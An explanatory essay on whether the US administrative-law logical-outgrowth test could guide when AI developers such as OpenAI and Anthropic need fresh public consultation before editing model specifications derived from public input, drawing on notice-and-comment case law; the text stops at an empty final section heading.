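# The logical-outgrowth test and changes to AI specifications drawn from public input

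## Public comment on regulations and public input on AI specifications

An AI specification is a published document in which a developer states how it intends its models to behave. The two best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Company staff write most of the text, but in a few cases developers have asked a sample of the public what a model should do and then written or changed passages based on the answers.

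Developers keep editing a specification after the public has contributed to it, because models gain new abilities, a passage turns out to be ambiguous, or company policy changes. Fixing a typo needs no new consultation, but reversing what most participants asked for probably does, at least if the developer wants to keep saying that the public helped shape the document. Nearly all edits fall between those two, and the developer has to decide which of them need new public input.

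US federal agencies have faced a version of this problem for decades. An agency that wants to issue a regulation generally has to publish a proposal and take comments. Comments would have little point if the proposal could not change afterwards, but once it changes, the public has commented on a different text from the one the agency adopts. Courts deal with this through the logical-outgrowth test. Whether the test could help an AI developer sort its edits depends a good deal on how similar public input on AI specifications is to public comment on regulations.

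### How an agency makes a regulation

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the procedure for public comment on regulations. The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the proceedings and the agency's legal authority. It must also include either the proposed rule, in full or in substance, or "a description of the subjects and issues involved". Since 2023, the agency must also post a plain-language summary of at most 100 words.

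Interested people can then send in "written data, views, or arguments". The agency may also hold oral hearings but usually need not. Corcoran (2023) describes this stage as a unique chance for citizens to take a direct part in writing the rules they will live under. Commenters need to know what a proposal is based on. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, lawyers have long understood the Act to require agencies to disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposal, including their assumptions and data.

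After considering the comments, the agency adopts the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. It does not have to do what most commenters wanted. It normally has to publish the rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Other parts of the Act let people harmed by the rule sue the agency, and a court can set the rule aside if the agency skipped a required step.

Section 553 does not cover military and foreign affairs, or matters such as grants, benefits and contracts. Agencies can also generally skip notice and comment for interpretative rules (which explain what existing law means), general statements of policy, and rules about their own organisation and procedure. They can skip it for good cause too, when prior comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", if they include that finding and their reasons in the rule. These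 exceptions are relevant to the comparison because AI developers describe many of their edits as clarifications and may need to make others quickly.

Section 553 does not address what happens when a final rule differs from the proposed one. Courts filled this gap case by case. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Under the Administrative Procedure Act* explains that they tried to balance an agency's freedom to respond to comments against the notice it owes the public. A final rule may differ from the proposed rule if it is a logical outgrowth of it, meaning that interested people should have anticipated the change. Otherwise, the agency must give re-notice by publishing the changed proposal and taking comments again before adopting it.

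### What an AI specification does

McMullan and Frazier (2026) call these documents "AI constitutions" in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* and define them fairly strictly, as texts that the developer trains into the model and that have final authority over other instructions. They count only OpenAI and Anthropic as publishing a stand-alone document of this kind. They exclude Google's app guidelines, Meta's acceptable-use policy and xAI's system prompts (standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation).

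A developer can use a specification to generate artificial training examples in which a model follows it, or bring it into the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The developer can also score the model's answers against the specification, as a reward during training or as a test afterwards. Anthropic reports that training on its constitution improved Claude's alignment and that the improvement survived later reinforcement learning (training by reward).

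OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out the behaviour the company wants and leaves open how to produce it. The company usually aims the text about zero to three months ahead of the present. OpenAI concedes that its models fall short of the Spec because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and can never cover every situation. To track the gap, the company released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples.

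An amendment to a regulation changes what people must do from its effective date, whereas an edit to an AI specification changes little until the developer trains a model on it. Even then, the training may not fully succeed.

Much of the Model Spec concerns conflicts between instructions. OpenAI calls its scheme for resolving them the chain of command, and the scheme gives every provision and every instruction one of five authority levels:

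| Level | What sits there | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Provisions of the Spec that hold in every conversation, such as hard safety boundaries | Nothing |
| System | Rules that OpenAI sets and can vary through system messages | Root |
| Developer | Instructions from whoever builds an application on the model | Root and System |
| User | Requests from the person using the model; defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity | Any higher level; users and developers can also replace the defaults by explicit instruction |
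| Guideline | Defaults for matters such as tone and style | Any instruction, or merely cues from the context |

A hard safety boundary overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, but a request for a roast generally overrides the model's low-level default against abuse.

The present order dates from September 2025. Until then, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the top level was called Platform and had the same authority as System. OpenAI renamed it Root and placed it above System. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a rewrite that kept this order and regrouped the guidance around five values. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". But he regretted that OpenAI had moved the principle on controlling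 side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Such a move could change how firmly a principle binds without changing its wording, so comparing the wording will not reveal every change.

McMullan and Frazier call Claude's constitution philosophical and concerned with the model's psychology. OpenAI pairs principles with sample prompts and good and bad answers, while Anthropic explains at length what honesty is and why it matters. Anthropic also considers cases in which Claude judges part of the constitution unethical, whereas the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool". Edits to the Model Spec will probably be easier to assess, since a reader can often point to the example or authority level that changed.

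### Who approves changes, and where the public comes in

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model. Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and a broad set of stakeholders from different functions approves the final updates. Dozens of people have contributed text, and many more from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other teams weigh in. Updates typically start from public feedback, problems that staff find in testing, changes in safety policy, or new products and capabilities. OpenAI's account includes no step at which outsiders approve an edit or the people it consulted see it before adoption.

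McMullan and Frazier describe Anthropic's constitution as likewise mostly the work of employees, with some outside consultation. Frazier (2026) is harsher in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, arguing that the labs write these documents "behind closed doors" and that nobody outside checks how they enforce them. He grants that some labs have experimented with more participatory methods, but thinks the experiments fall well short of what the documents' influence calls for.

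How much public input already exists depends on what one counts. In the loosest sense, the whole Model Spec is open to it. In February 2025 OpenAI put the text into the public domain, promised to publish new versions in a public repository and invited feedback. It also announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would no longer write a blog post for every update. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported that OpenAI invited opinions again with the October 2026 rewrite. OpenAI credits public feedback with many changes since the first release, and there is no particular reason to doubt this. But an outsider usually cannot tell which sentence was written in response to which complaint, and so cannot tell whether a later edit reverses that response. This process is closer to petitioning under Section 553, which lets any interested person ask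 an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, than to notice and comment, because people may ask for a change at any time, even if the developer has not proposed one.

A publicly derived specification is one that a developer wrote or changed, in whole or in part, on the basis of organised public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the clearest case. The researchers identified a target population, gathered principles from it and fine-tuned a language model on those principles, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They compared this model with a baseline they had trained on a developer's established principles. The publicly sourced model showed lower bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, and helpfulness and harmlessness. In this case, the participants' input is linked to the constitution as a whole.

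Only parts of the Model Spec have such a link, and it is not always clear which parts. OpenAI's February 2025 post described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI said that early insights had directly informed "some modifications", but cautioned that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The September 2025 release notes, which followed a public survey OpenAI called collective alignment, list clearer language on the confidentiality of system and developer messages, "as well as several other improvements based on public input". This could mean that the confidentiality wording was also based on public input, or that only the other improvements were. Checking a later edit against what the public said would require a better record.

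### A procedure that no developer has to follow

Section 553 places every duty on "the agency", so the Act does not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, and nobody can use it to challenge an edit to their specifications in court. Congress could try to change that, within limits. McMullan and Frazier argue that AI constitutions contain speech protected by the First Amendment, so a law dictating the values in them would face serious constitutional problems, while a law requiring developers to publish them would likely survive a court challenge. It is unclear how a court would treat a law that instead required developers to consult the public before editing. For now, any equivalent of re-notice has to be voluntary.

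There is a decent case against applying the logical-outgrowth test to AI specifications. Agencies consult the public before regulating in large part because regulations have the force of law and the people under them cannot opt out, whereas an unhappy ChatGPT user can switch to something else. A developer that applied the test to itself would also be judging its own case, and might find every edit foreseeable. Worse, developers have no obligation to consult, and might do so less often if each consultation became a standing commitment.

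The argument from exit is weaker than it looks because, as Frazier notes, these models often run inside other tools, so people may not know whose values are shaping the output, let alone have a way to switch. The other two are serious objections to a strict version of the test, under which small edits would trigger expensive consultations, and to a private version, whose results outsiders could not check. If a developer published its reasons for treating an edit as foreseeable, critics could at least dispute them.

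The practical reason to look for such a test is how often specifications change. OpenAI announced updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August and October 2026, five in under fourteen months. Several included copy edits too minor to justify a survey. But a developer that never consults the public again will eventually be citing answers about a text it has since replaced.

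In August 2026 the Working Group on AI Constitutionalism called for research in four strands: values, process and authority, technical methods, and enforcement. Its thirteen members include the political theorist Hélène Landemore, the legal scholars Richard Albert and Peter Salib, and Frazier. The process and authority strand covers how to select values legitimately, what gives any process the authority to bind a private developer, and how such processes fit alongside existing legal institutions. The group deliberately left the detailed questions unwritten and invited others to propose them before a call for papers. It also takes seriously the view that no single correct set of values exists to vote on, in which case the public's role might be to set the outer bounds and govern how conflicts are resolved.

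Frazier lists ease of amendment among the advantages of these documents, because developers can update them as people's wishes change. The same ease lets a developer later remove changes made in response to those wishes. When such a removal should trigger a new consultation would be a natural question for the process strand, but no published work appears to have applied the logical-outgrowth test to it. Applying the test to AI specifications is therefore an argument by analogy with regulations, and the analogy could fail wherever a developer's consultation differs too much from an agency's.

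## Sorting edits made before adoption from edits made afterwards

The logical-outgrowth test compares a proposed rule with the final rule from the same proceeding. It does not cover changes the agency makes to the regulation after adopting it. An AI developer could easily overlook this limit, because many of the edits it has to judge come long after any consultation has closed.

### Changes before adoption and changes after it

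Agencies have leeway to change a proposal before adoption so that they can use the comments they receive. The Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Memorandum*, a guide to the case law, traces the phrase "logical outgrowth" to a 1974 lawsuit against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The challengers complained that the final plan differed so radically from the proposal that they had received no meaningful warning. The court said that an agency "may and should draw on the comments tendered". A later court added that without this leeway, an agency that listened to comments might have to keep publishing slightly different drafts indefinitely.

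This leeway does not extend to a regulation already in force. Section 551(5) of the Administrative Procedure Act defines rulemaking as "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule". The Supreme Court read this in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015) to mean that an agency must use the same procedure to amend or repeal a rule as it used to issue it. So an amendment to a regulation that went through notice and comment needs its own notice, unless an exemption applies. This is true even if everyone could see the amendment coming, because courts measure foreseeability against a notice, and an unannounced amendment has none. In 2013, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to regulations, ruled against EPA's changes to an existing diesel-engine regulation because the agency had not given adequate notice.

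Delaying a rule can also count as amending it. EPA once made amendments final and then postponed their effective date indefinitely without taking comments. Judge James Hunter, writing for another federal appeals court, ordered the agency to reinstate all of them. An AI developer could similarly announce a change drawn from public input and then never train a model on it.

This distinction might also apply to AI specifications. Suppose a developer asks a sample of the public how its model should respond to pseudoscience, and most want the model to say plainly when a claim is false. Staff draft that rule, but before publishing it they limit it to claims that scientists broadly reject, because some participants worried about open scientific questions. Staff made this change during drafting, after the consultation, so the logical-outgrowth test fits it well.

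A year later, the developer lets users switch the rule off. This amends the rule after adoption, so an agency doing the equivalent would have to give notice again. In the same release, the developer adds homeopathy to the rule as an example of pseudoscience and calls the addition a clarification. It is a clarification only if the old text already covered homeopathy.

Edits made before adoption can make up much more of an AI consultation than of an agency's. For the survey behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four possible responses to each of several prompts, but OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Staff and reasoning models then worked out what changes to the Spec the rankings implied, and internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside. All of the new wording was therefore written after the participants had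 finished. OpenAI conceded that it had not checked the final proposals with them. It also wrote that to establish what they wanted, it would have to go back and ask them about each proposed change and its effects on the model, which is close to what an agency does in re-notice.

### When a clarification is really an amendment

The exemptions for procedural rules, policy statements and interpretive rules could all cover later edits. The procedural exemption is easy to apply. A developer can change who signs off on a release, or where it stores old versions, without asking the public again. The exemption for policy statements is harder to apply, because a developer could describe almost any edit to an AI specification as a policy statement. In *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety & Health Administration*, Williams (1993) took his definition from a 1947 government manual, which defines policy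 statements as those an agency issues to tell the public in advance how it proposes to use a discretionary power. It seems better to confine this exemption to announcements outside the specification, such as a plan to test a feature.

Most disputes would probably be about interpretation. In *American Mining Congress*, a regulation required mine operators to report certain lung diseases within ten days of a diagnosis. Operators had apparently asked whether an X-ray result could be a diagnosis. The agency replied in a series of letters that it could, if the miner had been exposed to the relevant dust and the X-ray scored at or above a set point on a standard 12-step scale. The mining companies argued that the agency should have taken comments on the letters, but the court held that it didn't have to because the letters were interpretive.

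An encyclopedia entry on the case, doc.surf's *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety & Health Administration*, lists the four questions the court used:

1. Without the new rule, would the agency lack an adequate legal basis for enforcement?
2. Did the agency publish the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations?
3. Did it explicitly invoke its general power to make law?
4. Does the rule effectively amend an earlier regulation that has the force of law?

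A yes to any of these questions means that the rule needs notice and comment, although later courts have given less weight to the second. The mining agency could have penalised an operator for hiding a diagnosis even without the letters. The letters added a numerical cut-off, but the court did not think a rule stops being interpretive merely because it draws "crisper and more detailed lines" than the regulation it explains.

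An agency can also change its interpretation of a regulation. *Perez* concerned whether mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. The Department of Labor said yes in 1999 and 2001, issued new regulations in 2004 after notice and comment, said no in 2006, and said yes again in 2010. It took no comments on any of these opinions. The D.C. Circuit had a doctrine against this sort of reversal because, as *Administrative Law Leading Case*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, explains, it reasoned that changing the interpretation of a regulation in effect amends the regulation. The Supreme Court rejected this theory because an agency that can issue an interpretation without notice can also withdraw it without notice. But the new interpretation still has to be consistent with the regulation.

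A rule does not become an interpretation because an agency calls it one. *A Handy "Rulemaking Versus Guidance"*, a checklist for agency staff, warns of several significant cases in which courts struck down "guidance" that was in effect a rule. Even judges find the line between rules and guidance hard to draw, and Williams repeated an earlier court's description of it as "enshrouded in considerable smog".

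An AI developer has good reasons to use a narrower exemption than agencies do. The justices in *Perez* stressed that interpretive rules lack the force of law. An agency usually puts its interpretation in a separate letter or memo and leaves the regulation unchanged. A developer normally clarifies its specification by editing it, and may then train models on the new wording as it would on any other passage. The Court relied on a dictionary that defines "amend" as changing the wording of something, and by that definition every clarification inside an AI specification is an amendment. A closer equivalent of an agency's letter would be a blog post, or a separate guide for the people who grade the model's answers.

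Justice Scalia agreed with the result in *Perez* but worried that an agency could write a vague regulation, take comments on it, and fill in the gaps afterwards without taking more comments. Agencies could do this because courts at the time largely deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulations. He wanted courts to decide what regulations mean without deferring to the agency. No court does this for an AI specification. The developer writes the text, interprets it and decides whether an edit is a clarification, so Scalia's worry applies even more strongly.

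A workable test would adapt the first of the four questions and ask whether someone who had only the old text could have marked the model's response as a violation. If so, an edit that spells this out is a clarification. If the old text clearly allowed the response, the edit is an amendment. Some passages fall in between because careful readers understood them differently. An agency may usually choose one reading of such a passage without notice. A developer should probably be able to do so only if its consultation record supports the choice, since picking a reading can change what the model does as much as writing a new rule.

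### OpenAI's own categories

OpenAI made a similar distinction when it sorted the proposals from its 2025 survey. It called a proposal a clarification if the behaviour participants wanted already fit the Model Spec's principles but the wording had "left room for interpretation", and a "change-of-principles" if the behaviour did not fit them.

These categories resemble interpretive rules and amendments, but OpenAI used them to decide what to do with proposals that all came from public input. A clarification in OpenAI's sense is based on participants' answers, whereas an agency may issue an interpretive rule without receiving any comments. The post does not say how OpenAI would classify an edit that its staff propose a year later. A developer that called such an edit a "clarification" would be giving it the credibility of a public process that the edit had not gone through.

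OpenAI's split also depends on what the existing principles already imply, which can be hard to say. To compare participants' preferences with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the text. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. But OpenAI warned that the result depends on which model does the ranking, because the Spec leaves so much open. One of its examples is the instruction that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which readers could apply differently. A participant's wish may therefore count as a clarification or as a change of principle, depending on how the Spec is read.

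OpenAI added that it is more reluctant to change provisions with greater authority, above all those at the top level, which it then called platform and now calls root. That reluctance doesn't determine which later edits need a new consultation, and section 553 has no comparable scale of authority levels. If the public has little influence over root-level text, little of that text will come from the public, and OpenAI can usually change it without undoing anything participants asked for. But a root-level provision that did come from the public would deserve more protection than a default about tone, because neither users nor developers can override it.

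### How long a consultation record lasts

A developer might reply that it does not need to seek public input again because it already has the public's comments. Courts have considered this argument mainly in cases where an agency tried to reuse old comments after a court struck down its first rule.

In 1979 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, adopted three protections for non-smoking passengers. One required airlines to ensure that passengers in a no-smoking section placed between smoking sections were not "unreasonably burdened". The Board revoked all three protections in 1981, but a court threw out the revocation in January 1983 because the Board had barely explained it. That May the Board revoked the "unreasonably burdened" provision again. This time it explained why, but relied on the comments it already had.

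In *Action on Smoking and Health v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1983), the D.C. Circuit struck this down too. The Board's explanation came too late if it was only supplying what had been missing, and a new rule would have needed new notice and comment. The decision rested mainly on the fact that one proceeding had ended and another had begun. The judges also wrote that the Act sets no "useful life" for a record of comments, but that its life is "not infinite", and people often quote that line as though the age of the comments decided the case.

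The age of the comments mattered when the court asked whether the Board could have skipped new comments for good cause. The existing comments were two to four years old, and new evidence about smoke in aircraft could have appeared since. The Board itself had relied on new evidence, the number of complaints it received while the protection was not in force. It also doubted that more comments would add anything, but the court would not accept an agency's doubts about the value of comments as a reason to skip them. Comments could have been useful, because the campaign group that sued had suggested ways to make the provision less vague, and vagueness was one of the Board's main complaints about it.

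Buckley (1994), in *Mobil Oil Corporation v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, was more willing to let an agency rely on old comments. EPA had taken comments in 1989 on how to treat mixtures of mining waste and hazardous waste. After a court struck down the resulting rule, the agency reissued it in March 1992 without taking new comments. EPA argued that the old comments, by then nearly three years old, were still fresh and relevant. Buckley agreed that a fresh record might make another round of comments unnecessary, but the agency itself had to find that the record was still fresh and support that finding in the record. Because EPA had not done so, the court struck down that part of the rule without deciding whether the comments were stale. It treated a second part, which applied an existing regulation to a particular kind of mixture, as an interpretation exempt from the comment requirement.

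In both cases the agency lost, even though it wanted to readopt a measure on which it had already taken comments. That should be the easiest situation for reusing a record. A developer's later edit will often be something participants never considered, which makes the old record harder to reuse. New evidence can also matter more than the passage of time. In *American Public Gas Association v. DOE*, the Department of Energy tried to repair its explanation for a rule by adding literature and data it had not used before, and the D.C. Circuit held that it should have taken comments on them.

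Two years may be a long time for AI specifications. Some of the answers that participants ranked in OpenAI's survey were already out of date when the company published the results in August 2025, because it had generated them before changing how its models handle unsafe requests. Even if people's values have not changed since then, a preference about how a chatbot should discuss self-harm, for instance, might not carry over to a model that can contact someone's family. Asking what has changed since the consultation would be more useful than setting an expiry date.

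### Two ways to treat later amendments

On a strict reading, the consultation ends when the developer publishes the adopted text, so each later amendment to a passage drawn from public input needs a new consultation. On a looser reading, the first consultation counts as a standing proposal, and the developer can keep amending the passage as long as participants should have anticipated the result. The law holds agencies to the strict reading, but a developer can choose either.

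The best argument for the strict reading is that agencies have leeway to depart from a proposal so that they can learn from comments, while an amendment a year later usually responds to something else. Participants who liked the original text also had no reason to defend it against repeal. Under the looser reading, a developer could adopt a popular rule, take credit for listening, and remove it once people stopped paying attention.

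Repeating OpenAI's survey, which had participants in 19 countries, for every release of the Model Spec would be excessive. Under *Perez*, an agency uses the same procedure to change a rule as it used to make it. Applied to the Model Spec, this principle would let staff freely edit what staff wrote and require a new consultation only for changes to passages that came from the public. That would remove most of the burden, as long as the developer recorded which passages those were.

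The case for the looser reading is stronger than the law suggests. OpenAI surveyed people about behaviour in particular situations rather than about a draft text, so publishing a text is a somewhat arbitrary end point. Comments on a regulation often contain technical evidence that can go out of date, whereas a view about honesty may last. The looser reading would also do less to discourage developers from consulting at all.

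Some case law supports giving weight to earlier chances to comment. A D.C. Circuit decision reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter (1990) concerned six metal-smelting wastes that EPA had removed from its list of hazardous wastes in 1980 and put back in 1988. The court rejected the complaint about notice because the challengers had already had two opportunities to comment. But EPA was restoring an earlier position, so the case gives less support to an edit that takes a specification in a new direction.

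The main danger of the looser reading is that a developer who compares each edit only with the previous version can make a series of small, foreseeable edits that add up to a specification no participant would have expected. Comparing every edit with the original consultation record would reduce this problem, but if the consultation was a broad survey, almost any edit on the same topic might look foreseeable.

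The strict reading seems the better default for publicly derived passages, with an exception modelled on *Mobil Oil*. The developer could reuse an old record if it published a reasoned finding that the record was still fresh and covered the edit. For proposals written by a researcher, OpenAI had a reasoning model judge whether participants' written justifications supported, refuted or did not address the intent of the change. A developer could run the same check on a later amendment. If most of the relevant justifications did not address it, the old consultation would be a poor basis for the edit. OpenAI has released its survey data, so outsiders could repeat the check, although it might work less well on amendments unrelated to the survey than on the proposals OpenAI drew from it.

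The Clean Air Act offers a compromise for edits that a developer adopts without a new consultation. As the D.C. Circuit (2026) explained in a dispute over a 2024 rule, EPA must reopen a rule if someone raises an objection of "central relevance" whose grounds arose only after the comment period. The rule normally stays in force in the meantime, though it can be suspended for up to three months. A developer could likewise let an amendment take effect and promise to reconsider it if someone raised an important objection that participants had no chance to make. The developer would initially decide which objections were important enough, as EPA did in that dispute when it found that none of the issues required it to reconsider.

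## Establishing what the public was asked

People can anticipate a change only from something they have seen. For a regulation that is the agency's notice, and for an AI specification it would be whatever participants saw before they answered. Two developers could therefore survey the same number of people and then make the same edit, but only the one that hadn't raised the subject with its participants might need to consult again.

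*Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983) was a dispute over lead in gasoline from small refineries. According to the Department of Transportation's memorandum, Judge Wald concluded that whether notice is adequate depends on how well it serves three purposes. It should expose the rule to diverse comment, treat the people affected fairly, and let them build up evidence for a court to review later. No court reviews an AI specification, so the third purpose mostly doesn't apply. The other two apply fairly well. A developer learns little about a rule from people who didn't know it was under consideration, and can't fairly claim that they helped write it.

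### Subjects and items the agency left out

The simplest cases are those in which the agency never mentioned the subject. *Kooritzky v. Reich* (Randolph, 1994) concerned employers who wanted to hire foreign workers and first needed a labor certification. This was the Department of Labor's finding that no suitable American worker was available and that the hire would not hurt American workers' wages or conditions. The application date set the foreign worker's place in the queue for a visa, and the wait could last years. If the worker dropped out, the employer could name someone else on the certification and keep the place.

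In July 1991 the Department proposed changes to its regulations. It said that it was only implementing a 1990 statute and making minor technical changes, and that certifications would remain valid indefinitely. Its only proposed amendment to the relevant section replaced "job" with "employment". In October it issued a rule that ended substitution. The Department had reasons for the change, including reports that people were selling certifications, but its proposal had given "not the merest hint" of it. Randolph wrote that "something is not a logical outgrowth of nothing" and so held the rule unlawful.

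The lower court had thought that immigration lawyers anticipated the change, because a leading member of the profession approved of it in print shortly afterwards. Randolph replied that approving of a rule is different from having had reason to anticipate it. He gave more weight to the fact that the Department had received no comments about substitution before the rule and more than a hundred after it, all highly critical.

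An AI developer could make the same mistake by telling participants at the start of a survey about tone that its safety rules will stay as they are, then loosening one of those rules in the next release. The assurance would have given participants who cared about safety a specific reason not to bring it up, which seems worse than not mentioning safety at all.

Leaving one item off a list can have a similar effect. The Fourth Circuit's *Chocolate Mfrs. Ass'n of United States v. Block* (1985) concerned WIC, a federal programme that provides food to pregnant women, new mothers and young children at risk of poor nutrition. Its existing rules allowed flavoured milk for women and children. When the Department of Agriculture proposed new rules, it named foods it was examining for excess sugar. Flavoured milk was not among them, and the proposal would have kept it on the approved list.

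According to a student's brief of *Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block*, the Department allowed 60 days for comment and received more than 1,000 responses. Of these, 78, mostly from local administrators of the programme, asked it to remove flavoured milk. The Department did so, and the chocolate manufacturers sued.

The manufacturers won on appeal. The Department of Transportation (whose account wrongly places the case in the D.C. Circuit) explains that the judges considered the detailed list together with the "total silence" about flavoured milk. The judges accepted that when an agency proposes to keep a practice, it may be warning people that it could drop the practice if commenters object. But here people could only conclude that flavoured milk was not at issue. The court thought the manufacturers should have had the chance to comment, even if their comments might have been futile.

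A developer therefore has to tell participants, before they answer, whether a list of topics is complete or only gives examples. If it says that it is reviewing how its model handles politics, sexual content and conspiracy theories, participants may reasonably assume that medical advice won't be affected. They have less reason to assume this if the developer presents the three topics as examples of a wider question about controversial requests.

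### Warnings from other participants

In *Shell Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in December 1991, EPA tried to defend two provisions that its proposal had not mentioned. In 1978 the agency had proposed a system for deciding which wastes are hazardous. Companies would mainly test their waste for four measurable characteristics (whether it was ignitable, corrosive, reactive or toxic), and a list of particular wastes would supplement the tests. The final rules of 1980 relied much more on the list and added the two provisions. One treated any mixture of a listed waste with other solid waste as hazardous until EPA agreed to exempt it. The other applied a similar presumption to the residue from treating, storing or disposing of hazardous waste.

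EPA admitted that the mixture provision had no direct counterpart in the proposal, but called it a clarification. Without it, a company could escape the rules by mixing listed waste with something harmless, and EPA argued that nobody could reasonably have expected that to work. The court answered that interested parties "cannot be expected to divine the EPA's unspoken thoughts" and that it was EPA's job to foresee the loophole and address it in the proposal.

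EPA also argued that some commenters had anticipated both provisions. The only comment it cited came from a chemical manufacturers' group and concerned how to classify a waste initially, rather than what happens after someone mixes or treats it. The judges added that even comments anticipating the provisions would not have been enough, because the agency itself must give notice.

Comments can still help establish notice. In an earlier case, a state attorney general's office had suggested an approach close to the one EPA adopted. EPA then warned of its approach two weeks before issuing the rule, and companies filed objections in the last days before EPA signed it. The court accepted this as adequate notice but admitted that it was stretching the test to its limits. In *Shell Oil* there had been no such warning, and EPA lost provisions that had been in force for about 11 years. The judges suggested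 that EPA could reinstate them temporarily, and EPA (1992) did so the following March.

*Shell Oil* bears on free-text answers and feedback forms. One participant might write that a model should alert the police when a user threatens somebody, and the other participants would not see that suggestion. By the court's reasoning, the developer could not justify adding such a rule by saying that the public had raised it. Its argument would be even weaker than EPA's, because commenters on a regulation can look up what others have submitted, and people taking a survey usually can't.

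While the survey is still running, a developer that likes a participant's suggestion can deal with this fairly easily by putting the suggestion to the remaining participants as a question, so that the notice comes from the developer.

### Options specific enough to answer

Naming the subject is not always enough. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA*, the D.C. Circuit (2007) reviewed a Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration rule on truck drivers' working hours. Drivers had to take 10 consecutive hours off duty each day. Under a 2003 rule, those with a sleeper berth in the cab could split the 10 hours into two periods in the berth, as long as each lasted at least two hours. A court had earlier criticised this exception sharply because it undercut the agency's own premise that every driver should have the chance to sleep for eight uninterrupted hours.

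In 2005 the agency published the 2003 rule as its "proposal" and asked what changes, if any, it should make. For sleeper berths it listed five options, "including but not limited to":

1. not letting drivers split the 10 hours at all;
2. accepting one continuous period of less than 10 hours, such as 8;
3. ending split periods, or setting a minimum for one of the two, "such as 5 hours, 8 hours, or some other appropriate level";
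4. changing how time in the berth affected the 14-hour limit on the working day;
5. letting only drivers who worked in teams use the permitted variations on sleeper-berth time.

The final rule required one period of at least 8 hours in the berth and another of at least 2 hours, in the berth or elsewhere. The drivers' association complained that the notice had been too broad and unfocused to comment on. The court agreed that a notice can be too general, and repeated Wald's requirement that an agency describe the alternatives "with reasonable specificity" so that people know what to comment on. But it held this notice specific enough, because the third option came very close to the final rule and the agency had separately asked whether drivers would still need a second period if the first lasted seven hours or more.

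The association also argued that the many critical comments that arrived after the final rule proved nobody had expected it. The court thought they might show only how strongly people disliked the rule. Randolph had given more weight to late complaints, but in his case nobody had commented on the subject beforehand. So an angry reaction to a model update is weak evidence that the developer gave too little notice, though it would be stronger if the consultation record contained nothing on the subject.

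The court also struck down the increase in the daily driving limit from 10 hours to 11, because the agency had disclosed the method of its computer model of driver fatigue too late for comment and had not explained some of the steps. The agency had used the model in a cost-benefit analysis before raising the limit. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that the risk of a fatal crash more than doubled between the 10th and 11th hours of driving, according to the crash data behind the model. The model put the increase at only 30%, partly because the agency had plotted the crash figure for "13 hours or more" at hour 17 on its risk curve, without explaining why.

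According to the Department of Transportation's account of *GPA Midstream* (2023), a later pipeline case, a safety agency published a risk assessment for large transmission pipelines, then extended its final rule to gathering pipelines, for which it had offered no data. The court held that an agency must disclose the critical information justifying a proposal while people can still comment on it.

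An AI developer might have similar information. For example, it might be considering limits on emotionally intimate conversation because its own tests found that some users became dependent on the model. Participants who don't know about the tests may treat the question as a matter of taste and vote against the limits. Their answers would be sincere, but they would have answered a different question from the one the developer was deciding.

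### What participants saw in Collective Constitutional AI

For the Collective Constitutional AI model, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, invited about 1,000 US adults in 2023 to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The organisers supplied some initial statements, and participants could add their own for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 votes per person.

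In one respect, a vote on statements about what the chatbot should do gives better notice than many federal notices. Each statement is a rule that people can accept or reject, so anyone who voted on it knew that the organisers might adopt it or leave it out. Someone who dropped or narrowed that rule before adoption could make a good case that voters had been on notice.

The record is weaker evidence of how people thought the rules should fit together. A person might agree that a chatbot should protect users' privacy and also that it should help to prevent violence, without learning that the two could conflict. An edit that put preventing violence ahead of privacy would affect both statements, but the votes on them would not show that anybody had considered that priority. The researchers also turned the statements into principles for training, which made the text differ further from what people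 had voted on.

*Shell Oil* is awkward to apply here because participants wrote many of the statements themselves. However, the organisers put those statements to other people for a vote, which makes them more like options that an agency has taken from a comment and published in a revised notice than like comments that stay in a file. It seems reasonable to count them as notice to the people who saw them. But somebody who voted early could not have seen a statement added later, and most people saw only a small share of the statements.

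### What participants saw in OpenAI's survey

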